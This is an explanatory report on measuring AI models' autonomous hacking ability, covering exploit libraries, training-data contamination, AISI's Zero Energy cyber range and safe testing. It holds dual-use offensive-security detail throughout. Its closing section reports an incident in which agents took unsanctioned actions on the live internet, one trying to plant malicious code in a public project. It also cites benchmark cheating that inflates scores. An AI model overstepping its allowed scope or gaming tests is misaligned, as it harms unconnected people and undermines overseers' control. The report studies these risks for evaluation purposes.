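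Incalmo shows that an evaluator would also have to keep the software around the model fixed. It lets a language model choose general tasks, such as scanning a network or taking over a machine, and specialised programs carry them out. With Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo captured a key asset in 37 of the 40 networks, while the best ordinary agent using the same model did so in only 3. Smaller models also succeeded in most networks when they used Incalmo. An evaluator who compared an old model in an ordinary agent with a new one in Incalmo would mostly be measuring the difference in software.

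No published study appears to have used a pure classical planner as a fixed reference for successive generations of AI models carrying out intrusions. Corrêa and colleagues compared model generations with fixed planners, but only on written problems. Wang and colleagues left older automated systems out of the CheckMate comparison because those systems lacked reproducible implementations and could not run without human help. An evaluator who wanted to use one of them today would probably have to rebuild it.

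An answer key would be easier to produce, and MHBench already has reference solutions for ten networks. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports a later test of two language models on eight MHBench scenarios. With no defenders and a 60-minute limit, the agent captured all 6 flags in one small network and 20 of 30 in a larger one. Singer and colleagues' ordinary agents had done far worse on MHBench as a whole, which suggests rapid improvement, but the two studies used different measures. The later paper counts flags, while Singer and colleagues mainly measured whether an agent captured at least one key asset. The two networks were also chosen partly because the agent had done well on them. Scoring the logs from both studies against the same answer key would have measured the change much more clearly.

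## How does the supply of exploits change the score?

A planner can use only the exploits in its library, so its results depend on the library as well as on its planning. In the four-machine example, if the library has no exploit for the step from A to Goal, the cost of the best plan rises from 20 to 35. If it also has none for the step from B to Goal, the planner returns "no plan", although the planner, the network and its flaws haven't changed.

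An evaluator who sees only the plans can't tell whether the library has too few exploits or the network is well defended. The missing exploit also distorts comparisons with AI models. An agent that wrote its own exploit for the step from A to Goal would reach Goal at a cost of 20, and would seem to beat the "optimal" plan by 43%.

On *PentestEval* (2025), a set of 12 practice scenarios, the scanner Nuclei completed the attack in 4 of 36 runs. Nuclei works from a library of templates and uses no language model. Three of its four successes were in the one scenario that its templates fully covered.

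*PentestEval* also gives a rough idea of how much supply matters compared with planning. It tested its own chain of language-model steps, which lists a target's possible weaknesses, discards those that don't apply, chooses the next attack and writes the exploit. The chain succeeded in 31% of runs. Success rose to 50% when experts supplied the list of weaknesses, to 53% when they also did the discarding, and to 67% when they chose the next attack as well. A good library and a scan give a planner something like the experts' list, and choosing the next attack is the planner's own job, so supply accounted for about 22 percentage points and planning for 14. There were only 36 runs of each kind, and the proportions are probably different for newer models.

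### Growing and ageing libraries

Vendors constantly add exploits for new flaws so that customers can test their systems against the latest risks, as Lucangeli Obes and colleagues point out. These additions also change the standard against which an agent is measured. Suppose this year's library lacks the exploit from A to Goal and next year's has it. An agent that takes the route through B in both years totals 35 each time. This matches the planner in the first year, but in the second the planner's route totals 20, so the agent's total is 1.75 times the planner's. The agent seems to have got worse even though only the library has changed.

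Freezing the library prevents this, but a frozen library has no exploits for flaws that researchers discover later. The direction of the error depends on whether the evaluator also changes the targets:

| Library | Targets | Planner's results | A model's apparent progress against the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Same | Stay the same | Too high if newer models have read about the targets |
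| Frozen | Newer software | Get worse | Too high |
| Updated | Same | Stay the same or improve | Too low |
| Updated | Newer software | Could go either way | Mixes the model's progress with that of exploit writers |

Freezing both is the only way to keep the planner's results stable, but the targets eventually become too easy for the models. *CVE-Bench* (2025) consists of 40 serious published flaws in web applications. Its best scores in March 2025 were between 10% and 25%, depending on the source and on how much the agents knew about the flaws. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had reached 90% on the original version, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026). The benchmark's maintainers had meanwhile corrected the scoring rules, so scores on the old and new versions aren't directly comparable.

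A frozen library also needs the old software that its exploits attack. *SEC-bench* (2025) describes an automated system that tried to rebuild 898 published flaws from public reports and succeeded with 200. The system could usually compile the software, but only 39% of its attempts to trigger the flaw succeeded, partly because the published demonstrations were missing, inaccurate or obsolete. An evaluator who stores the exploits without the vulnerable programs may be unable to run them a few years later.

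### Exploits that work on one machine and fail on another

Whether an exploit works depends partly on the target's memory protections. *An Algorithm to Find Optimal Attack Paths in Nondeterministic Scenarios* (Sarraute, Richarte and Lucángeli Obes, 2011) describes an exploit that works more often when the operating system lacks certain protections.

Such protections can greatly reduce the number of flaws a model can exploit. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 898 real flaws (not the same 898 as in *SEC-bench*), each with an input that triggers it, and two hours to turn each one into a working exploit. With standard protections switched off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and GPT-5.5 on 120. When the researchers repeated those successful tasks with the protections on, the models succeeded on 45 and 21. A library that listed all 157 of Mythos Preview's successes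 without mentioning the protections would offer the planner 112 steps that the model couldn't carry out on a normally protected machine. The planner would then look too strong if the evaluator only compared plans, and its plans would often fail if the evaluator ran them.

An agent can sometimes write a working exploit when the lack of one would stop a planner. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 15 real web applications and on eight internal networks with 156 machines. In one run, GPT-5.5 tried a ready-made exploit from a public library against a vulnerable service, but the exploit failed. In another run, the model wrote its own exploit and took over the machine.

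An agent that writes its own exploits doesn't have a steady supply, however. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, present KEX-bench, which has 45 tasks based on 40 published flaws in the kernels (the central parts) of Linux and Windows. They ran GPT-5.4 five extra times on every task, giving it a small program that triggers the flaw:

| | Solved per run | Solved at least once in five runs | Expected if every attempt had the same independent chance |
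|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 8 to 13 of 25 | 21 of 25 | About 23 of 25 |
| Windows | 3 to 6 of 20 | 7 of 20 | About 15 of 20 |

On Linux, an evaluator who saved every successful exploit would soon have about twice as many as the model produces in an average run. On Windows, the model mostly failed at the same tasks each time, so saving its exploits would help much less. A model's score can therefore depend on whether it keeps the exploits it wrote in earlier runs.

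### Knowing about the flaw in advance

Evaluators often test agents both with and without information about the flaw. In 2024, GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 published flaws when given a description and 7% without one, as *xOffense* (2025) recounts. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar comparison on 1,507 real flaws, but asked agents only to trigger each flaw, which is easier than exploiting it. In KEX-bench, agents always received a description of the flaw and the code that repaired it, and in some runs they also received the program that triggers it.

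| Test | Extra help | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on 15 flaws | Description | 7% | 87% |
| *CVE-Bench*, best agents | Description | 13% | 25% |
| CyberGym, GPT-4.1 | Description | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| KEX-bench, Claude Opus 4.6 | Program that triggers the flaw | 33% | 69% |
| AgentCyberRange web applications, GPT-5.5 | Hints about the flaws | 16% | 33% |
| AgentCyberRange internal networks, GPT-5.5 | Hints about the network and its flaws | 32% | 46% |

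In tests since 2025, the extra help raised success by a factor of about 1.5 to 3. A planner has even more help because its library contains finished exploits, which puts an agent that has to find the flaws itself at a disadvantage in the comparison.

More information doesn't always help. In *CVE-Bench*, an agent called AutoGPT did better without descriptions of flaws, because it found ones that were easier to exploit than those described.

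Even when a test withholds the description, a model may have read about the flaw in training, because most of these flaws were public. A flaw that nobody has reported, often called a zero-day, is a better test of discovery. One scenario in *PentestEval* depended on a zero-day, and none of the tested models found it. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which are also old models by now, found 25 unreported flaws when Wang and colleagues ran them on the then-current versions of 431 open-source projects for CyberGym. Those discoveries are strong evidence that models of that period could sometimes find new flaws, and the failures on a single scenario are only weak evidence against that.

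### What models may have read in training

Reading about a flaw in training, which researchers call data contamination, can raise a model's score on old targets. Let k be the share of the targets that the model has read about, v its success rate on those, and u its success rate on the rest. Its overall score is then

S = (1 − k)u + kv.

Suppose that u is 20% and v is 50%. A model that has read about only half of the targets scores 35%, and a newer model with the same skill that has read about all of them scores 50%. A planner with a frozen library would score the same both times, so comparing the models with the planner would wrongly suggest that the newer model is more skilled.

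Researchers look for this effect by comparing flaws published before and after a model's training cut-off, the date at which its training data ends. The largest such comparison here is CyberGym's:

| Model | Success on flaws from before the cut-off | Success on flaws from after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 |
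| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The largest is for GPT-4.1, which triggered 8 of the 142 newer flaws but would have triggered about 14 at its success rate on the older ones. Chance could explain that gap, but so could a real benefit from training. Without descriptions, GPT-4.1 triggered 3.5% of the flaws both overall and among those published after its cut-off. This counts against a large effect, although the second figure represents only five successes.

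Other comparisons are less informative. *SEC-bench* compared 15 flaws from before the cut-off with 15 from after it and also found no significant difference. But the two models it tested triggered a flaw in only one of 60 attempts, so the comparison could hardly have detected an effect on that task. Jang and colleagues did not calculate a difference for KEX-bench, because only three of its flaws were newer than any model's documented cut-off.

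Older and newer flaws can also differ in difficulty. In *JavaVulBench* (2026), which tests whether models can spot flaws in Java code, up to 59% of the test flaws predated a model's training cut-off. The four strongest models still did better on the newer flaws, and the paper suggests that the older ones were harder. If so, the comparison could hide a benefit from training on the older flaws.

*PentestEval* found no consistent advantage for older flaws across all the stages of an attack. All nine models listed weaknesses more accurately when the flaws were older, but wrote fewer working exploits for them. For GPT-4o, 73% of the weaknesses it listed were correct in the older group and 26% in the newer one, while 6% of its exploits worked in the older group and 55% in the newer one. Training may have helped the models to recognise old flaws but not to exploit them. Another possible explanation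 is that the "newer" group included flaws with no public record, which would be harder to look up even for a model that had memorised none of the flaws in training.

More direct evidence of contamination comes from Cybench, a public set of 40 security puzzles. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. These figures reflect corrections that lowered some older models' scores because of contamination. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) argues that cheating during the test also inflates scores, and that several leading developers report cybersecurity results without checking for it. A cut-off date offers little protection if an agent can look up the answer online, which is one reason to disable web search, as Jang and colleagues did.

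Contamination can't explain every success. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 wrote a working exploit for a browser flaw first reported in October 2025, after the model's cut-off in August. The exploit worked with the browser's main protections off but failed when the researchers switched them on.

### Agents that leave the action set

ExploitGym also shows how often agents use flaws that an evaluator didn't list. Each target contained a hidden flag that an agent could read only by running code without permission. The researchers counted a success only if the agent had used the flaw they gave it:

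| Model | Flags captured | With the given flaw | With another flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |

Usually the agent found a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. Occasionally it decided the given flaw was unusable and searched the program for another. A planner whose library contained only the given flaws could not have produced any of these attacks.

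The counting rule changes how far apart the models are. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 37 flags if only exploits of the given flaw count, but by 16 if exploits of any flaw count. Wang and colleagues chose the stricter rule for ExploitGym because it gives every agent the same problem. The looser rule is closer to what an attacker cares about. A fixed action set has the same effect as the strict rule. An evaluator can't correct for this effect with a constant factor, because the share of flags captured through a flaw other than the given one ranges from 17% for GPT-5.4 to 58% for Opus 4.6.

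Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with AgentCyberRange. Their scoring program accepts an attack on a web application only if it targets a page on the reference list. GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images, but the flaw didn't count towards the score because it wasn't on the list.

An evaluator could give the planner an invented action that represents exploiting an undiscovered flaw, as Harp and colleagues suggested for defenders. The result would then depend on the cost assigned to that action. Suppose a new exploit for any one step in the four-machine example costs 12. The planner would use it between B and Goal, for a total of 5 + 12 = 17. At a cost of 16, that route would total 21, so the planner would return to the route through A, which totals 20. Nobody knows the right cost, and it presumably falls as models get better at finding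 flaws.

### What the remedies give up

One remedy for contamination is to write new flaws and keep them private. Irregular does this with puzzles that each test a single skill. On its hard puzzles, the best models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late that year. Contamination is unlikely to explain that rise, but changes to the software around the models may have contributed. Irregular publishes only aggregate results, so outsiders can't check whether the puzzles resemble real flaws.

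Liu and colleagues took a more open approach and published their dataset of 110 web flaws. They built 36 of the flaws themselves, and another 18 were previously unknown flaws in real software, which they reported to the developers before using them. Publishing the dataset lets others check and reuse it, but later models can also be trained on it.

Using only flaws from after the model's training cut-off avoids most of the problem, but there are few of them. Each new model also has a later cut-off and needs a new set, so the targets can't stay fixed.

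Evaluators can also change the goal on every run. In KEX-bench, for example, an agent may have to write a randomly chosen value to a randomly chosen place in memory, so it can't succeed by copying a finished exploit with the old values in it. *ExploitBench* (2026) also uses fresh values, and its checks flagged 429 attempts that contained fixed addresses. None of those attempts earned credit. Changing the values takes the evaluator little work, but a model can still remember the method and fill in the new ones, so *ExploitBench* doesn't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

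Evaluators can also give every agent the same information about the flaw. This reduces the advantage of having read about it in training and makes the comparison with a planner fairer. But the test then no longer measures whether an agent can find flaws, which is one of the abilities that have improved most.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) propose a "basket" of typical attacks that evaluators update over time, much as statisticians update the basket of goods they use to measure inflation. An evaluator could treat a growing exploit library the same way and, before replacing the old version, run the planner with both versions on the same targets. If the lowest cost fell from 35 to 20, the whole change would be due to the library. This comparison works only while the planner can reach the goal with both versions.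 If it returns "no plan" for newer targets with the old library, there is no old figure to compare with the new one.

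## How does the test network change the score?

The same agent can get very different scores on different networks, even with a fixed exploit library. Researchers use four kinds of target, which differ in how much of a real company they reproduce.

| Target | What happens when the attacker acts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical model | A planner updates a list of facts | Anything nobody wrote down as a fact or an action |
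| Simulator | A program calculates the outcome from rules or probabilities | Behaviour of real software that the rules don't cover |
| Cyber range | Real operating systems and programs respond | Usually staff, customers, years of leftover equipment and a security team |
| Live company network | The company's own machines and people respond | Repeatability, since nobody can restore the whole company to its earlier state |

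Test networks further down the table are more realistic, but the evaluator has less control over the conditions. A planner can attack the same network model a thousand times under identical conditions, whereas a company changes between tests, and its security team may learn from the first one.

### How much detail a model needs

Boddy and colleagues had to decide how much detail to include in their model of the insider Bob's office. With too little detail, a planner returns trivial plans, such as one in which the attacker gains full control of the server and then reads the secret document. An agent's progress along that plan could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, even though nearly all the difficulty is in the first step.

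If a network model is too detailed, down to single network messages, plans fill up with uninteresting steps and are much harder to generate. Such a model also has "a very short half-life", because even a minor change to the network means extensive rework. A typical problem in the insider model had up to 300 facts. As a rough illustration, if each fact independently has a 0.1% chance of becoming false in a given week, there is a 74% chance that all 300 are still true after a week (0.999³⁰⁰). With ten times as many facts, the chance is 5%. Many wrong facts would not affect a particular plan, but someone has to check which ones do.

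Boddy and colleagues chose an intermediate level of detail. The actions in their model can represent a possible flaw but can't establish that it exists, which would require, for example, working through the firewall's actual rules. That is good enough for warning a defender but less suitable for an answer key, which has to be right about whether a route works. A cyber range can support a more detailed model than a live network, because little in it changes unless its builders change it.

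### Training in a simulator

Agents that learn by trial and error need many attempts, so researchers usually train them in simulators. Schwartz (2018), in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulator and trained agents that knew only the network's layout and the available scans and exploits. The agents found optimal attack paths in several simulated networks, but the method was practical only for small ones. Schwartz did not test the agents on real machines and considered more realistic simulators a necessary next step before commercial use.

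Schwartz preferred trial and error to planning because a planner needs a model of what each exploit does, which is hard to keep up to date. But the simulator needs the same kind of model, so an agent trained in it can only learn what whoever built it included.

Some of those lessons would probably make an agent perform worse on real machines. In Schwartz's simulator, an exploit that has just failed has the same chance of working on the next attempt, so an agent can learn to repeat it until it works. On a real machine, as Hoffmann pointed out, the exploit would usually fail again. It is therefore still largely an open question whether agents trained in simulators can attack real systems, and a high simulator score is weak evidence that they can.

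### A range with no planted route

Cyber ranges run real software, so exploits fail there for the same reasons they fail elsewhere. AISI's most demanding range is Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts it with The Last Ones, a weakly defended network with a planted route to the goal. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route.

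AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped build it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture. The designers also used threat modelling, working out in advance who might attack the system and how. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim is to test whether models can find and use an attack path in such a network without help.

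The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own system for managing accounts and permissions. Administrators have a dedicated computer for their most sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run protective software. According to Zorz, an agent started on an attacker's computer connected to this network, but without login details for any company account. AISI gave it the goal of gaining administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section, with no further guidance.

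AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Exact 95% interval | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74 to 100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72 to 100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs. The lower end of the interval is the success rate p for which p¹² = 0.025, or about 74%, so the model might still fail about one run in four.

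Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that an unrelated fault in the test equipment cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Leaving that run out is reasonable, but counting it as a failure would lower the bottom of the interval from 72% to about 62%. Excluding interrupted runs can also inflate a slow model's score, because a long run is more likely to hit a fault and may be long because the agent is struggling. With only one interrupted run, any such effect is small.

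The successful agents formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, rather than only trying known attacks in turn. Zorz reports that this work drew on cryptography and the internals of operating systems and network protocols. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

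The five hours in that headline refer to the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes, roughly a third of the median time, and cost about $50. Thesis9 also warns against comparing the five hours with the five months that AISI spent building the range, since building a network and breaking into it are different tasks. AISI has not published a time for human attackers on Zero Energy that would allow a fair comparison.

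### Which way the limits push the score

AISI and press accounts of its technical report describe many differences between the test and an attack on a real company. Some of these differences raise the score and others lower it.

| Feature of the test | Probable effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Safeguards disabled | Higher than an ordinary user of the public model would get |
| No security team watching or responding | Higher |
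| A setup error that opened internal systems | Higher |
| Some Windows protections switched off | Higher, if the agents' routes depended on this |
| Security updates only up to a date before September 2026 | Higher, if the agents used a flaw that later updates fixed |
| A small network | Unclear, since there are fewer ways in but also less to search |
| No cloud services, real users or leftover old systems | Unclear, since these add both defences and weaknesses |
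| No human guidance, and limited work on the software around the model | Lower |

The builders switched off the Windows protections because they worked poorly on virtual machines. The lack of cloud services matters because most organisations now rely on them to check who is logging in. AISI says a network without cloud services is unusual today.

Disabling the safeguards was the right choice for measuring ability, and it treated all three models alike, but the result doesn't measure how often someone using the public version would succeed. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and that it offers a more permissive version only to approved security users.

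AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is convincing as a claim about this range, because better software, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the models' results. But the models could succeed less than 74% of the time against a real company of similar size, which might have an alert security team and no easy way into its internal systems.

### An unintended foothold

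An error in the network's configuration changed which part of an intrusion the test measured. The agents should have had to break into the company's outward-facing machines before they could reach its protected internal services. Instead, they could reach those services from the start. They still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively began with a foothold.

If e is the chance of getting in from outside and r is the chance of reaching the goal from there, an attacker completes the whole intrusion with probability e × r. The 12 successful runs are evidence about r but provide almost none about e. An agent that could get in half the time would succeed from outside only 50% of the time, even if r were 1. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

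The error has less effect on the comparison between models, because all three had the same advantage. It also makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failures stronger evidence of its limits, since it failed despite an easier start than AISI had intended. But AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

Setup errors can also make a range harder. If a service on the only route to the goal fails to start, every agent scores zero and the broken network looks secure. An evaluator can find such a fault by having a person follow the planted route before the test, but this check is only possible on ranges that have one.

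### What a planted route adds

A planted route guarantees that the test has a solution, so an agent that fails has missed something it could have found. It also gives the evaluator a list of steps for measuring partial progress. On Zero Energy, nobody knew beforehand whether the goal was reachable, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have been almost impossible to interpret if the Astra models had not reached it.

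The drawback of a planted attack route is that it tends to make success more likely. The test's builders have to think of the route first, so it usually consists of techniques that people already know and that a model may have read about. An agent that suspects it is in a test also has good reason to keep searching, because test builders rarely set impossible tasks. An attacker facing a well-defended company can't assume that a route exists and might give up sooner.

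Removing the planted route doesn't guarantee a hard target, though, because networks contain accidental weaknesses, like the default passwords and loose firewall rules that AEGIS found in the Singapore exercise network. How secure a network is depends on how well its builders carried out the design, and Zero Energy contained at least one mistake.

The distinction matters for OpenAI's risk rating, which places GPT-6.2 Astra at "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity. One criterion for that level is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new attack from start to finish on a hardened target. AISI considers that its results support the rating. The agents' new techniques are strong evidence that the model can devise new attacks, but the evidence that it can carry one out from start to finish is weaker because the agents could skip the first stage.

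### What defenders would change

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but nobody to investigate alerts, disconnect machines or reset passwords. An agent could therefore take any amount of time and set off any number of alerts, as long as the automated protection didn't stop it.

Both Astra models scored 100% on the range, but the absence of defenders may have hidden a difference between them. If a security team had a 5% chance each hour of noticing an attack and ending it, an attack of GPT-6.2 Astra's median length (15.4 hours) would finish before the team stopped it 45% of the time (0.95¹⁵·⁴). An attack of GPT-6 Astra's median length (42.6 hours) would finish only 11% of the time (0.95⁴²·⁶). The 5% is invented, and detection probably depends more on what an agent does than on how long it takes, so a slow, careful agent might do better than a fast, noisy one.

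Real security teams also vary widely. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recently sent red teams, specialists who act as attackers, against two organisations that run critical infrastructure. The red teams gained control of the system that manages accounts at both organisations, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). One security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, while the other noticed nothing. Two organisations are too few to show what is typical, but the hourly chance of detection at the second was apparently close to zero. An evaluator who adds defenders to a range therefore has to decide how good they should be, and the score will depend heavily on that decision.

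### Could a planner have listed the routes?

Nobody deliberately built an attack route into Zero Energy, but the Astra models reached the goal 23 times in total, so at least one route existed. If planning software could have found such a route beforehand, AISI could have used it to score partial progress.

SpecterOps had relevant experience, since it makes BloodHound, a tool that maps attack paths. Its website, which carries Frank (2026), *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI's Call for Collective Cyber Defense*, also advertises ranges for checking AI models "against known completion paths". An attack-path map would probably have shown any route made up entirely of known techniques and recorded permissions, and builders who wanted a secure network would then have closed that route. A planner with the same techniques and the same map would have returned "no plan", which would have been correct for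 its model of the network but wrong for the network itself.

The setup error is one reason, because a planner that worked from the design would not have accounted for it. In the four-machine example, a mistake that leaves A open to anyone at Start cuts the real lowest cost from 20 to 10, but a planner with the original table still returns 20. Scanning the finished range could have corrected the planner's facts, if the scan covered that kind of mistake.

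Better facts would not have supplied the missing actions, because the Astra agents devised some of their techniques during the attack. Those techniques also relied on fine details of software and protocols, which Boddy and colleagues' middle level of detail leaves out. A model that included these details would need rework after every update.

The builders could have added an invented exploit for every machine, as Harp and colleagues suggested for undiscovered flaws. The planner's list would then probably have included the real sequence of machines, but it would also have included a huge number of others, with no way to tell which would work. Even a network of ten machines that can all reach one another has 109,601 routes from the first machine to the last that visit no machine twice.

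The smallest number of undiscovered flaws that an attacker needs would be a more useful result. The builders could find it by having the planner minimize a total in which each invented exploit counts as 1 and each known action as 0. A network that requires three such flaws is probably harder to break into than a network that requires one, although the difficulty also depends on how hard each flaw is to find. The number would describe Zero Energy's design, but it wouldn't predict the agents' routes.

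The logs from the 23 successful runs could supply the missing actions, so an answer key for Zero Energy is more feasible than it was before the test. But the key would be based on the Astra models' methods, so it could give too little credit to a later model that took a different route.

### When every run succeeds

A range that a model solves in every run can't show that a later model is better. The existing tie also doesn't show that the models are equally good, because a model with a true success rate of 90% has a 28% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, and one with a rate of 99% has an 89% chance.

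The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to the Astra models also looks larger on Zero Energy than on CyScenarioBench, a broader test with several scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% on CyScenarioBench and GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%. Success on a single network such as Zero Energy can go from 0% to 100% when a model gains the one ability it lacked, so the Zero Energy result is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra is the stronger model, but not of how much stronger it is.

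The two Astra models still differ in time and cost, since GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 36% of its predecessor's time and 39% of the cost. An evaluator could make this difference show up in the success rate by applying a stricter limit to the existing runs. With a limit of 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in about half of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in at most 5 of 11, because the other six took at least 42.6 hours. A token limit would be fairer than a time limit, because run time also depends on how fast the developer's computers are. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens.

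A harder range designed to be just beyond today's models could be too easy by the time it is finished. Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of task the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months.

Irregular's FrontierCyber test has more room at the top. It uses real software and hardware and sorts its challenges into four levels:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
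|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The test separates the two models overall, but neither solved any Elite challenges, so that level can't yet separate them. Both models also did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels don't reliably rank difficulty for AI models.

The US Department of Energy describes another approach, its Stormbreaker testbed, which makes a scenario progressively harder until the model fails. The difficulty at that point is the score, so scores don't hit a ceiling as long as testers can keep making the scenario harder. Stormbreaker also lets users change one part of a test at a time, such as the tools or the environment, and measure the effect.

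Zero Energy has at least four conditions that AISI could vary in this way: the starting point, the security team, the missing Windows protections and the security updates. Testing the original and each of the four changed versions 12 times would take 60 runs, or about $10,000 in model costs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median per run. Changing one condition at a time could still miss effects that appear only when several conditions change together. A security team, for example, might make more difference when an agent has to break in from outside, because the attack would probably take longer and give the team more chances to notice it.

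## Why is it hard to run these tests safely?

Some exploits crash their target when they fail, so an attack can do unintended damage. This is a bigger problem for an evaluator who executes the plans than it was for Hoffmann, who assumed that nobody would.

In Sarraute's simulator example, each attempt has a 0.85% chance of crashing the target machine. At that rate, one attempt on each of 100 machines would have about a 57% chance of crashing at least one of them (1 − 0.9915¹⁰⁰). Somebody can restart a crashed machine on a cyber range, but a crash on a company's network may interrupt work that other people depend on.

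A crash can also distort the next measurement. Suppose the first agent tested on the four-machine network crashes machine A, and nobody restarts it. The lowest-cost route for the second agent now goes through B, at 35 instead of 20. If the evaluator still uses the original plan for comparison, even a perfect second agent will seem to have taken a route with 1.75 times the lowest possible cost. Holm and Helgeson avoided this by restoring every machine before each run, but evaluators can only restore machines they control.

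### Actions that nobody can read beforehand

An evaluator can check a planner's attack before running it. Each action in the Core Security model has a source machine and a target machine, which the planner must choose from the machines listed in the problem, so another company's server can't appear in a plan unless someone has listed it. The evaluator can also delete any action known to crash its target, then read the finished plan line by line.

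This check isn't perfect. The example exploit that Hoffmann prints has two effects, control of the target and an increase in total time, so a reader would learn nothing about crashes from it. A wrong address in the network map could also send a real exploit to the wrong machine. But these errors are in a finite list, so someone can look for them.

An agent with a command line has no such list. It can write a new program, combine tools in an unexpected way or switch to a machine that looks more promising. The evaluator can control what the agent's computer connects to, but can't list everything the agent might try.

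One solution would be to let the agent choose only from a fixed set of tasks that other programs carry out, roughly as Incalmo does. The evaluator could then review the possible actions in advance. But this would rule out newly invented techniques like those the Astra models used on Zero Energy, which were some of the best evidence of the models' ability.

### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's tests acted against people and organisations unconnected to the test. AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, an agent took action on the live internet that went beyond the test's intended scope. The table combines AISI's figures with the number of affected Mythos 5 runs from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

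| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it says that several attempts came close to succeeding and that alert people, rather than a technical barrier, stopped them.

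Mythos 5 acted out of scope in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If both models were equally likely to act out of scope and every run were independent, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left material online that later agents found and used. This makes the nine out-of-scope Mythos 5 runs weaker evidence than nine independent cases would be.

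The same problem can affect ordinary scores. The confidence intervals for completed runs on AISI's ranges are based on the assumption that one run can't help another. If an agent can leave notes where the evaluator won't erase them, later runs may continue the work of earlier ones instead of being independent attempts.

AISI says the agents took these actions to complete their assigned task, and it identifies several causes. It had deliberately given them internet access so they could download tools. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents not to involve outsiders, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary.

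The test also had no dedicated live monitoring. AISI's general security system detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began, and staff then stopped every run within about an hour.

Some tasks were also set up wrongly. In a number of runs, the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks probably make models more likely to break rules, but this can't be the whole explanation, since agents sometimes broke them even when they had everything they needed.

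AISI asks readers to interpret the incident cautiously. It involved a few events under very specific conditions, with the developers' safeguards switched off. AISI can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The agents did not break out of their sandbox, the isolated environment that separates them from AISI's other systems, and it was unclear when they understood that their actions affected the real world.

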